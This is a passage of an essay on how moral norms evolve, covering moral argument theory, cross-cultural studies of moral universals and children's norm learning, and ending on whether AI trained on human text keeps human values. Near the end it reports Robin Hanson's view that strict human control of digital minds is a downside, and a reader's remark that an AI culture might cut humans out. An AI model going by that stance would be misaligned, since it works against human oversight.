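change in *L* = *k*(*M* − *L*) + *khL*(1 − *M*)

Both groups move towards the average opinion in the town, because that is what they hear from the people they meet. Liberals also get an extra push towards the advantaged opinion. When one weights the two changes by the size of each group and adds them, the movement towards the average cancels out:

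change in *M* = *kqhL*(1 − *M*)

Opinion in the town therefore shifts faster when the argument advantage is larger or when the town has more liberals. Even a tiny advantage eventually produces unanimity, provided that nothing else interferes and somebody holds the advantaged opinion at the start, whereas a small bias in the two-norm model led to a stable mixture. This is a model of selection, since nobody in the town invents a new opinion.

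Researchers measure the argument advantage by asking people which arguments support each answer to a moral question. In Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (2022), participants answered a moral question yes or no, then ticked the general arguments that supported their answer, such as that someone would otherwise be denied their rights, and the arguments that a person with the opposite answer would give. The advantage of "yes" is the share of four kinds of argument (harm, violence, fairness and liberty) that a participant thinks support "yes", minus the share they think support "no". If two of the four support "yes" and one supports "no", the advantage is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers then average this score over participants.

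People mostly don't credit their own side with all the good arguments. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found broad agreement within both the United States and the United Kingdom. Scores from liberals and conservatives had a correlation of 0.92. But the participants judged the arguments after decades of change, and an opinion that has been gaining support may also gain a reputation for being the fair one. Nobody has directly tested whether people in 1975 would have given the same scores.

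### Same-sex marriage and abortion

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues first compared these scores with 44 years of American polling and found that a position's long-term success was strongly related to its support from individualizing arguments. The comparison covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. A later analysis of 35 policies, in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support.

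The difference between gay rights and abortion best illustrates the theory. Both issues set a personal freedom against religious tradition, and American liberals and conservatives disagree about both. Yet opinion changed dramatically on gay rights and hardly at all on abortion. Arguments for same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while arguments against it appeal mostly to authority and purity, which carry little weight with liberals. Both sides of the abortion debate have individualizing arguments, one based on a woman's freedom to choose and the other on the wrong of killing. Nautilus quotes the researchers as saying that affirmative action and suicide resemble abortion in this respect.

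In the 2025 worldwide study, the opinion that homosexuality can be justified had an argument advantage of 0.57, and the odds of a person holding it (the share who agree divided by the share who disagree) grew by a factor of about 1.9 each decade. The opinion that abortion can be justified had an advantage of 0.20, and its odds grew by a factor of about 1.3 each decade. If both opinions started with 20% support, after thirty years at those rates about 64% of people would accept homosexuality and about 37% would accept abortion.

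A correlation with trends doesn't prove that arguments cause them, so the group has also looked at who changes. Eriksson and colleagues report that American liberals who discuss politics more often are more likely to hold liberal moral opinions, especially where the argument advantage is large. Among conservatives, discussion makes little difference. The theory predicts this pattern, although people with firm liberal views may just enjoy discussing them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025), which gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments mostly persuaded conservatives. Earlier experiments of this type had mixed results.

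Jansson and Strimling also point out that opinion has changed too quickly for generational differences to explain it. Many adults must have changed their minds, and most of the models of cultural transmission leave this out.

### Forecasts made in advance

A theory that fits past trends may have been adjusted to fit them. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, therefore published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next results of the General Social Survey came out. The survey has asked Americans about moral issues since 1972. The researchers used past trends to estimate how fast opinions with a given argument advantage tend to move, then calculated where each opinion should be at the next survey.

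They first tested the method on old data, using polls only up to 2010 to "predict" 63 opinions in 2018. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 6.7 when assuming no change and about 5.3 when extending each opinion's past trend. The test was incomplete because they had measured the argument advantages after 2010.

The real forecast did less well. Because of the pandemic, the survey took place in 2021 instead of 2020 and moved from interviews to the web, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. For the 60 opinions covered, the theory's typical error was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and extending past trends worked equally well. The theory got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions.

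Some of the largest errors were on topics in the news. Between the surveys, a police officer murdered George Floyd, protests spread across the country, and a mob attacked the Capitol. Tolerance of speech by people who advocate military rule shifted by roughly 11 points, against the forecast. When the researchers removed 14 items connected with these events, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change for 76% of the rest and did better than the extended trends. They had not planned this exclusion in advance, so this result deserves less weight than the main one.

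A coin toss is also too low a baseline for these percentages. Nearly all the trends in American moral opinion have been toward more liberal views, and the opinion with the argument advantage is nearly always the liberal one. Someone who knew nothing about arguments and always guessed "more liberal" might have done about as well. The theory's distinctive claim is about the speed of change, and the forecast was less accurate on that. It explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed, or 39% without the excluded items. On spanking, for example, the forecast was a change of about 2 points, but opinion moved by about 12. The researchers have published forecasts up to 2030, and single events should matter less over a longer period.

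### Other countries

If arguments drive the change, opinion should move in similar ways wherever people use the same arguments. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues in the United States*, used American polls on 98 issues together with British polls. On the 27 issues that pollsters had followed in both countries, the pattern of change over half a century was almost identical. Acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly, acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly, and support for the death penalty fell. But the two countries share a language, a lot of television and much of their political history, so contact between them may explain part of the similarity.

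The 2025 study was much larger, covering 33 issues and 94 societies. Strimling and colleagues took the opinions from two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s, and had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments. Ratings in the two countries agreed almost perfectly. When the researchers repeatedly split the societies into two random halves, the patterns of change in the halves always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. Across the 33 issues, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change. For an advantage in binding arguments, those based on loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation was −0.65, so opinions with that advantage tended to lose support.

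Strimling and colleagues' theory failed most clearly on immigration. Survey respondents judged that individualizing arguments favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, with an advantage of 0.47, yet support for the idea fell. The researchers suggest that this happened because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the consequences, factors the theory does not take into account.

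By the estimates that use all available data, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 of the 33 issues and in the opposite direction on 11, though often only slightly. The other three issues had either no measurable change or no argument advantage. Of the 19 successes, 16 were about sex, marriage, gender roles, reproduction, drugs or ending one's own life. The misses included several issues on which harm or fairness to other people is central. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly across 35 societies. So did acceptance of public meetings against an ethnic group, and slightly fewer people thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free.

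Concern for liberty in private life therefore seems to explain the results better than concern for harm and fairness does. The theory puts all three concerns in one category, so its main score does not separate them. Scoring each concern separately could show whether liberty explains most of the results.

### Everyday behaviour after twenty years

Polls ask about controversial issues, while etiquette is about everyday behaviour such as eating, talking and spitting. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 study, used a survey to measure norms for everyday behaviour. Its 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours would be in ten situations, using a six-point scale. The 150 combinations included laughing in a library and kissing in a job interview.

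The researchers also asked whether someone who disapproved of each act would find it inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless. People in very different societies gave nearly the same answers, but the societies differed more in how much each complaint mattered. Where people put individualizing concerns ahead of binding ones, everyday norms were generally more permissive and relatively lenient about vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

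Twelve of the behaviours had appeared in a survey from the early 2000s, which allowed a comparison over twenty years in 22 societies. On average, the norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points on the six-point scale. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, and listening to music on headphones in nearly all of them. Norms against arguing and flirting became stricter.

Rules about inconsiderate behaviour tightened, as the researchers had expected. They had also expected people to grow more tolerant of vulgarity as concern about purity declined, but their statistical model showed norms becoming stricter for the behaviours that people most associate with vulgarity. The researchers suggest that vulgar behaviour may count as a kind of indirect harm, because it offends others. As people become more considerate, they might object to vulgarity in public even if they care less about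 it themselves.

That finding is fragile. Cursing, as clear an example of vulgarity as any in the survey, became slightly more acceptable, and its rating rose in 59% of the societies. The rating for kissing fell by only 0.07 points. Flirting fell the most, by 0.34 points, but people may have become stricter about it, especially at work, because they worry about harassment. Most participants were students or other young volunteers, and a comparison of only two dates cannot show whether the change was gradual.

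### Why disgust kept some norms and lost others

If the finding about vulgarity held up, it would offer a way to reconcile the etiquette books with the polls. Disgusting behaviour at table offends other diners, which is a kind of harm, so the rules against it would have lasted. Rules against homosexuality would have lost support because what two people do in private offends only those who choose to think about it. The distinction between public and private fits most of the evidence, but the everyday-norms study doesn't test it, because it included no questions about spitting, nose-blowing or anything else that would measure disgust at bodily fluids.

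The conflict arises partly from how arguments are labelled. The surveys behind moral argument theory use "purity" for arguments that an act is disgusting, that it violates standards of decency, or that God would disapprove of it. Such arguments could lose support because fewer people believe in God, even if disgust remained just as strong.

A simpler explanation is that there are stronger arguments against some of the rules than against others. Hardly anyone has a serious interest in spitting at dinner. Banning it restricts people's freedom very little, treats everyone alike and protects them from infection, so individualizing arguments and disgust both favour the ban. They conflict over homosexuality, because a ban denies some people the chance to live with the person they love, and disgust is one of the few reasons for it. In the polls, opinion on homosexuality moved towards the individualizing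 arguments and away from disgust. Disgust may preserve only norms that have no strong argument against them.

The history of interracial marriage supports this explanation. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, note that American laws against such marriages relied on the language of purity, and that today even the vast majority of conservatives approve of interracial marriage. Many people now feel disgust towards those laws and towards racism in general. Clark and Fessler list smoking and meat-eating among the other things that liberals have learned to find disgusting. People's disgust can thus shift from one side of a question to the other within a few generations, which makes it hard to predict moral limits from disgust.

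Disgust at racism may depend on a different process from disgust at spit. A child needs to learn a lot of history and politics to be revolted by a segregation law, but probably very little to be revolted by somebody else's mucus. The innate bias, if there is one, would then protect a fairly small group of norms about bodies, food and waste. Its influence on the rest of morality would depend on what each culture teaches people to associate with dirt.

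### Whether the appeal of harm and fairness is innate

Moral argument theory assumes that nearly everyone responds to individualizing arguments, and an innate tendency to do so would easily explain this. The evidence is consistent with such a tendency. In data on moral concerns that Strimling and colleagues had from three international studies, people in every society relied more on individualizing concerns than on binding ones.

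But an appeal that everyone feels cannot produce a trend by itself. In the formula for the whole population, the change is proportional to *q*, the share of liberals. If everybody were a conservative in the theory's sense, and so responded equally to harm, fairness, loyalty and purity, opinion would not change. The trend depends on people who don't respond to binding arguments, so an explanation of it must account for why some people ignore appeals to authority and purity. Societies differ a great deal in this respect. On a scale that measures the priority of individualizing over binding concerns, Ethiopia scored −1.9 and Sweden 1.3 in the 90-society study. Societies with strong religious belief scored much lower.

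The speed of change also suggests that something besides human nature is responsible. At the rate the worldwide study found for homosexuality, a view could go from 1% support to 99% in about 140 years. If the same pressure had acted throughout recorded history, opinion would have settled long before the first poll. Either the arguments have only recently become persuasive, or people have only recently been free to use them.

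Ronald Inglehart's modernization theory supports the first possibility. He argued that people who no longer worry about money and safety care more about self-expression and individual rights. Some studies have found that people who grow up in secure conditions rely more on individualizing concerns. If so, a long period of poverty or war could slow or even reverse the trend. Strimling has stressed the second possibility, telling Nautilus that opinion changes only if people use effective arguments and discuss the questions. An innate concern about harm and fairness could then have existed for thousands of years without much effect on norms that nobody was allowed to question.

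The two explanations can both be true, and neither requires the liberal trend to be innate. Humans may be born ready to care about suffering and unequal treatment, but whether that concern outweighs obedience to a priest or a parent seems to depend heavily on their society.

### A direction or an attractor

The two-norm model showed that an opinion can spread steadily even if learners do not favour it. To show that a morality is an attractor, researchers would need to find societies approaching it from different starting points, including from beyond it, and slowing down as they got close. The polls mostly show societies that started on the same side and moved in the same direction.

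Societies have not been steadily converging either. Strimling and colleagues found that societies with more liberal moral concerns were already further along when the surveys began, and that they then moved faster, measured in odds. When the leading society moves faster, the gap widens until almost everyone in that society already agrees. Large differences remain. The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026) describes Pew Research Center findings that fewer than 14% of Christians in each European country surveyed thought contraception morally unacceptable. Catholic teaching on contraception, abortion and divorce had much wider support in other parts of the world.

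In the model of moral arguments, everyone eventually holds the advantaged opinion on every issue, but only because the researchers keep the argument advantages fixed. In reality, opinions change the circumstances that people argue about. For example, support for immigrants' rights fell as more immigrants arrived. Adultery has also become less acceptable around the world, although attitudes to most other sexual behaviour have relaxed. This happened even though people in the study thought that individualizing arguments slightly favoured tolerating adultery. When people can leave a marriage or never enter one, a promise to be faithful may seem more binding on those who choose to make it.

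## What comparison between societies shows about the limits

Polls mostly track countries that already had much in common. Anthropologists have described a much wider variety of societies, from forager bands to kingdoms, and their accounts better show the range of human morality.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse make the best-known recent case for moral universals in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which arise when people can do better together than alone. They use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to derive seven types of behaviour that they predict people everywhere will consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.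 Bravery and respect for superiors are included because rivals can settle a dispute without fighting if they show their strength and the weaker one gives way.

To test this, the researchers used a large archive of ethnographies and a sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each of the seven behaviours appeared as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs they had picked out. The coders disagreed a good deal at first, especially about fairness, because the third coder had counted any praise for sharing as fairness. They discussed the differences until they agreed.

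The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admire open theft because it shows that the thief fears no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, however, described respect for property as good.

This score is less impressive than it looks. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and the definition of respecting property required people not to steal "from your group at least". The theory also allows people to condemn cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves are loyal to one another during a robbery. With enough ingenuity, one could explain away many exceptions this way. Still, the coders looked for a society that generally despised people for helping their relatives or admired them for cowardice, and they found none.

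The absence of exceptions rules out more when more societies provided evidence. The coders found approval of helping relatives in 47 societies and disapproval in none. If these were independent random cases, one could be 95% confident that at most about 6% of societies take the opposite view. For fairness, which had evidence from only nine societies, the limit is about 28%.

### Counting words in 256 societies

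In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used computers to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words associated with each behaviour, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from each list. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which percentages indicated that a moral value was present.

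| Moral value | Hand-coded, 60 societies | Computer, same 60 | Computer, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The computer's figures are poor evidence about any particular society. The computer agreed with the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs, but this is a low standard because so few paragraphs contained each value. A program that marked family values absent from every paragraph would have agreed with the coders 94% of the time. Of the 579 paragraphs in which the computer detected family values, the human coders had found them in only 110.

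Word counts also cannot distinguish praise from blame, so the larger study could not test whether people everywhere consider these behaviours good. It does suggest that moral vocabulary in ethnographies differs little between regions or between farmers, herders and foragers. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found more apparent exceptions. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes.

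### What the seven rules allow

In ancient Rome, a father could leave a newborn outdoors to die. Aztec priests killed captives as offerings to the gods. Slave owners in the Americas bought and sold people until the nineteenth century. In some communities, families still kill daughters who elope.

None of these practices contradicts the seven rules. A Roman could be devoted to the children he chose to raise, and an Aztec priest could believe he was serving his gods and his city. Slave owners appealed to property rights, and Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own other people. They also suggest that where elders arrange marriages, people may consider it honourable to punish a couple who defy the elders.

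A rule such as "help your group" doesn't specify who belongs to the group. The Bedouin and the people of Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, could condemn theft at home while accepting theft from outsiders. Among the Bedouin, according to an ethnographer whom Alfano and colleagues quote, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, people treated it as a good joke when their own boys stole vegetables from another village.

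Societies can also agree on two values and disagree about which matters more. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness instead of his father if the two conflict. Some of the study's categories are also wide enough to include opposite rules. Taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises both counted as reciprocity. In an older dataset of 168 societies, revenge by a victim's relatives was a moral duty in 38, legitimate but not a duty in 52, and not legitimate in the rest.

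The seven rules therefore limit which subjects a morality covers much more than how it allows people to be treated. Both a welfare state and an empire that lived by raiding its neighbours could accept all seven.

The list may also be too short. In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* makes a similar criticism about disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality may concern cooperation, because infidelity, for instance, breaks an agreement. But researchers who look for seven categories chosen in advance are unlikely to find others. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes an alternative that derives the categories from traditional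 lists of acts said to bring divine punishment.

Leaving out purity matters because disgust at bodily fluids, rotten food and incest is among the most plausible innate biases. Yet PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports a survey of 3,902 people in 19 countries in which purity was the moral concern most strongly related to differences between cultures. People can share a feeling of disgust and still differ greatly in how much moral weight they give it. In the encyclopedia entry *Morality*, Barrett (2026) still treats it as an open question whether any moral universals exist.

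### Why a universal norm need not be innate

Even a norm shared by all societies could have spread from one to another or been inherited from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues chose a sample designed to reduce it, but they acknowledge that it is not a complete solution. If borrowing and common descent meant that their 47 societies with evidence about family provided only 15 independent cases, the share of societies that could be exceptions would rise from 6% to about 18%. No sample can remove the problem altogether, because all living societies descend from the same early humans, who may have passed on some norms through teaching as well as genes.

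Separate societies can also arrive at the same norm because they face the same problem. People who live together need ways to share food, raise children and stop quarrels, and perhaps only a few ways work. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that such convergence would be implausible if every society had found exactly the same solution, but that people with similar general abilities and similar problems would be expected to find roughly similar solutions. Those abilities include statistical learning, which could lead children everywhere to expect act-based rules.

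The theory of morality as cooperation does not depend on innateness either. Alfano and colleagues compare moral systems to eating utensils, which come in many forms but do the same job. Instincts, customs and institutions could all support cooperation. Curry and colleagues, replying to Bloom, add a separate hypothesis that evolution produced several specialised moral instincts, and they predict that moral values in each of the seven areas will be moderately heritable. Such heritability would not show that the values people share are innate. Heritability measures how far genes account for differences between people, so it does little to explain why nearly everyone approves of helping relatives.

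### How children come to follow local norms

Comparing children of different ages across societies provides more direct evidence of how people acquire norms. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) tested 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, from foragers to residents of large cities. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of about the same age.

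Before choosing, participants watched a short video of a local adult discussing the two options. Adult participants always heard both options described as acceptable. Just over half of the Americans shared, compared with about a fifth of the Shuar of Ecuador and of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. The researchers then showed adults in seven of the societies two more videos, with the speaker calling sharing right in one and wrong in the other, and asked which was more correct. People were more likely to have shared if others in their society preferred the message that sharing was right, even when the analysis controlled for their own preference. This suggests that they were following a local norm as well as a personal conviction. But they gave their opinions after choosing, so their choices may have influenced their answers, and seven societies are few for such a comparison.

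Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about ten. In six societies, some children watched a video with the generous or the selfish message before they chose. By the study's estimates, a child with a 40% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have had roughly a 74% chance after the generous one and a 19% chance after the selfish one. A model in which these effects developed in the same way in every society fitted the data better than one in which they developed differently in each.

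So a shared way of learning can make societies more different, because children use it to learn different norms. House and colleagues found little sign that children resist rules because they are selfish. The generous message had a larger estimated effect than the selfish one, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Taken alone, the experiment fits Sripada and Stich's Pac-Man thesis, in which children absorb whatever norms surround them. But it involved only one choice and a small reward. A child who keeps an extra reward because an adult on a screen approves has not yet learned a norm or taught it to anyone else.

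### Is the capacity for norms itself learned?

House and colleagues interpret the similar pattern of development as evidence of a universal psychology for responding to norms. That psychology could itself depend on teaching. Children in many countries learn to read at about the same age because that is when schools teach them.

This possibility fits Heyes's view that explicit thought about rules is a "cognitive gadget". One of her arguments against an innate mechanism for norms is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, researchers told children aged four to thirteen that members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was not allowed. People even disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. Heyes argues that a mechanism specialised for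 moral rules should not make this mistake.

But this mistake might be useful, because what most people do is often a good clue to what they will insist on. Evolution could therefore have produced a specialised mechanism that relies on this clue. Heyes anticipates this reply and objects that defenders would need independent evidence of when such a mistake was an advantage.

She also questions whether people have a strong innate urge to punish rule-breakers. In laboratory games, people give up money to punish a cheat who has done them no harm. Studies outside the laboratory in Western countries find that people rarely punish such cheats when nobody is watching. If the urge is weak, punishment may protect an odd norm less than the experiments suggest, and whether the norm lasts would depend more on its content.

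Heyes proposes a way to settle the dispute, based on Chomsky's argument about language. If children grasp something about norms before they have had enough evidence to learn it, they probably have an innate tendency to develop it. Evidence of early development is not enough, because toddlers can learn from things adults don't intend as lessons, such as visible anger or casual remarks about the neighbours.

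A nativist can answer that even a learned capacity may handle some norms more easily than others. Haidt and Joseph (2004) had already argued this in *Intuitive ethics*. They compare moral learning to learning what to fear, since people easily learn to fear snakes but are very hard to make afraid of flowers. Similarly, they argue, people are prepared to react to suffering, cheating, disrespect and impurity, and each culture builds its virtues on these reactions. They doubt that any upbringing could instil some imaginable virtues, such as loving all people equally or deferring to those who are smaller, younger or weaker.

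They have little evidence for what people are prepared to learn. They compared five works on human universals, cultural differences and other primates, and found that all five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. The analogy with fear is suggestive, but they report no attempt to teach children the unlikely virtues. Several religions have taught universal love for centuries, so people can evidently learn it as an ideal, though it is less clear whether they can live by it.

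Heyes's theory is mainly about the mental processes that handle norms, so the hypothesis about moral limits could survive even if she is right. But she also touches on the biases that the hypothesis requires, and complains that Sperberian biases have been hard to study because they combine so many vaguely specified factors.

### Attractors that can move

If people learn part of their moral psychology, a society can change that part. *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality* (2024) reviews evidence that people's informal theories of what makes an act wrong, or a person bad, vary and can change through social learning. Such theories could spread because they are easy to use or because they improve their users' reputations.

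The weight people give to intentions, as opposed to outcomes, could be one example. Barrett reports that it seems to differ between societies. Judging by intentions is more demanding because, when someone breaks a pot, an observer can see the damage but has to work out whether the person meant to do it. A society might move from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions if fair-minded judges earned respect.

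However, an attractor isn't always movable just because the bias behind it is partly learned. In the two-norm model with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.08, the share of the valley that holds the ban on spitting moves towards 80%. Suppose half of this bias is innate and children learn the other half from whatever mixture of norms they see around them. The learned half then favours the present mixture, which only slows the change. The share still ends up at 80%, but its distance from 80% shrinks by 5% per generation instead of 10%.

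The result is different if the learned half comes from somewhere else, such as a religious doctrine. If the doctrine alone would take the valley to 20%, the two halves together take it to 50%, and it stays there for as long as people keep teaching the doctrine. The result therefore depends on whether the source of the learned bias can persist independently of the norm. Schools, scriptures and courts could all persist in this way, and they have differed greatly between societies.

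### Moralities that nobody has tried

A practice may be missing from every country only because nobody has yet tried it on a national scale. A perfect survey of the world's societies in 1800 would have found no country where all women could vote in national elections, and an anthropologist might have wrongly concluded that political equality between men and women was impossible for humans.

The modern record has the same weakness. The sources that Curry and colleagues used appeared between 1704 and 2009, a short period in human history, and ethnographers were unlikely to visit societies that collapsed quickly.

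Bloom points out that some utilitarians think relatives have no special moral claim on them, and that some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that these views may be outliers, or attempts to invent new morals that will perhaps fail because they are not stable ways to cooperate. To test this, researchers would have to follow communities founded on such views until the founders' grandchildren were in charge. The kibbutzim came close to such a test when they raised children communally, and most of them abandoned the practice within a few generations. Parents' attachment to their own children may explain this, but so may prosperity or the example of the surrounding society, and one movement in one country is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

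## Arguments about an AI that learns human culture without human biases

A large language model may be the first learner of human culture that lacks innate human biases. Hadza foragers, Roman fathers and the founders of kibbutzim lived by very different norms, but they all had bodies and childhoods, which a language model lacks. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly written by humans, and its developers then train it further by rewarding some of its answers.

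### Starting values and later values

Two questions about such a learner are easy to confuse. The first is whether a single model trained on human text would acquire values within the human moral range. The second is whether values would stay within that range once AI systems learned mainly from one another.

The answers could differ because human biases have already filtered the text. People wrote down the rules they remembered and the stories they thought worth telling. A model that imitates this text closely could express ordinary human values even if nothing inside it resembles disgust or love for a child. But if later models learn from that model's output, human biases may not filter it again. In the two-norm model, human text sets the starting share of each norm, and the new learners' switching probabilities determine where the shares end up.

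A translator with no sense of humour could produce a fairly funny version of a joke book by following the original closely. But if a second humourless translator worked from that version, a third from the second's, and so on, none of them would notice when a joke stopped working, so we could infer little about how funny the tenth translation would be from the first.

An AI without human biases would still have some biases of its own, and a long chain of such AIs would tend to amplify them, as chains of learners do in models of iterated learning. Those biases need not be very different from human ones if every new AI also trains on the old human archive, because they will then come partly from human writing, however much AI-written text is in the training data. The danger that they will be very different is greatest if AI-written text crowds out the archive, or if the AIs' other training outweighs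 it.

### How far people can change

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI makes value drift much worse. In a passage quoted by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hanson says that human culture already allows people to hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits. He says genetic engineering will widen the range further, and "ems", his word for software copies of human brains, may do so too. Other kinds of AI could in principle have any values, but he expects them at first to fill social roles close to those of humans. He also doesn't think faster change is worse in itself. If a society of AIs changed as much in ten years as a human society does in a thousand, he would say their values had drifted equally far.

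Garfinkel thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and perhaps hard constraints, and that AI systems would not need to share them. Anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI. He answered "Certainly not arbitrarily far" when another participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology.

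He does not think values have driven history, though. In his view, people took up farming first and many of the values followed; they did not start farming because they had become less egalitarian or keener on slavery. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. His guess adds to the worry about AI, which would change how people live as well as introducing a new kind of learner.

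Hanson's own earlier post, *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015), supports Garfinkel to some extent. It discusses examples from a book by Joseph Henrich. Chilli peppers contain a chemical that triggers a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them routinely. Children gradually come to enjoy them, without pressure, because they want to be like people they admire. In another example, people who had watched someone tough report little pain from electric shocks had lower and steadier heart rates when shocked themselves. Hanson concluded that human preferences are surprisingly but not completely plastic, and that there are probably things culture cannot make people like.

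The chilli example shows that people can learn to like something despite an innate aversion to it, but the aversion remains. Chillies burn every new child, so each generation has to learn to enjoy them again, and if admired adults stopped eating them, the habit might soon die out. An AI that read about chillies would have no aversion to overcome or return to. If some moral norms are like a taste for chilli, people can hold them only as long as something sustains them, whereas AI systems might hold them indefinitely without effort.

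Hanson returned to the dispute in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that we can infer very little from an AI's training about what it will want once it becomes powerful. Hanson objected that this reasoning would apply to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. Some people responded that AIs would change faster than human descendants, or that human desires are less pliable. He replied that culture can also change values quickly and makes humans "quite pliable".

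This comparison holds only for changes that culture can make. Distant descendants with our genes would still find chillies painful, and most would probably still love their children, whatever their society taught. Genetic engineering could remove these tendencies, and human descendants might then drift as far as AIs. Hanson expects such engineering, so his position is consistent, but it gives no reassurance about AI because it only adds a second group of descendants to worry about.

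His later posts treat drift as a danger in its own right. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* is about norms that an individual can hardly change because everyone in a community shares them. Such norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the worse ones fail. Hanson thinks this competition has weakened as cultures have merged and become safer, so norms now drift away from what keeps a society going. His main example is falling fertility.

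Hanson expects digital minds, like humans, to take their norms from culture and to have about the same natural tendency to drift. But selection would differ because their makers could copy them faster than their economy could grow. This would push wages down to subsistence, and poverty and war could then eliminate failing cultures as they did in the past. Strict human control could stop digital minds from forming cultures of their own, and he considers the resulting drift a neglected downside of AI safety efforts. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that market competition among AIs will solve the problem, provided that people neither love AIs enough to shield them from markets nor fear them enough to tie them to human culture. A reader objected that the most obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out altogether.

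Hanson uses "drift" to mean a culture's movement away from norms that help it survive, which is different from leaving the human moral range. A culture of AI workers that devoted no resources to play, friendship or the care of the weak might survive very well. Strong selection could therefore correct drift in Hanson's sense while moving values out of the human range faster than chance would.

### Whether language can carry values

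Whether even the first model would acquire human values depends on how humans acquire them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed that human values are mainly concepts learned through language. In his account, the brain's cortex builds a model of the world by prediction, much as a language model does, and words such as "justice" get their meaning from a web of associations within that model. Innate drives, such as those for food and warmth, strongly control behaviour while people are hungry or cold, but once these needs are met, people largely follow values they have absorbed from those around them. Millidge calls the details speculative and almost certainly wrong in places. If the outline is right, a model trained on human text could acquire much the same values in much the same way.

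Steven Byrnes, who also studies the brain with AI in mind, rejects part of the comparison. Language models absorb culture by predicting it, but he thinks people absorb it because innate drives make them want to, and they especially copy the habits and preferences of people they see as high-status. For example, a girl who admires her aunt comes to want what her aunt wants, whereas a model trained on the aunt's letters learns to predict what she would write next.

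This objection alone doesn't show that human values have limits, because a drive to copy admired people is a context bias and would work equally well if the aunt admired cruelty. Byrnes's other point is more relevant. He thinks every human movement draws on something people find motivating by nature, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or righteous indignation. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. A model trained on human text wouldn't either, because it would have no such campaigns to imitate, but the idea might be no harder for it to adopt than any other.

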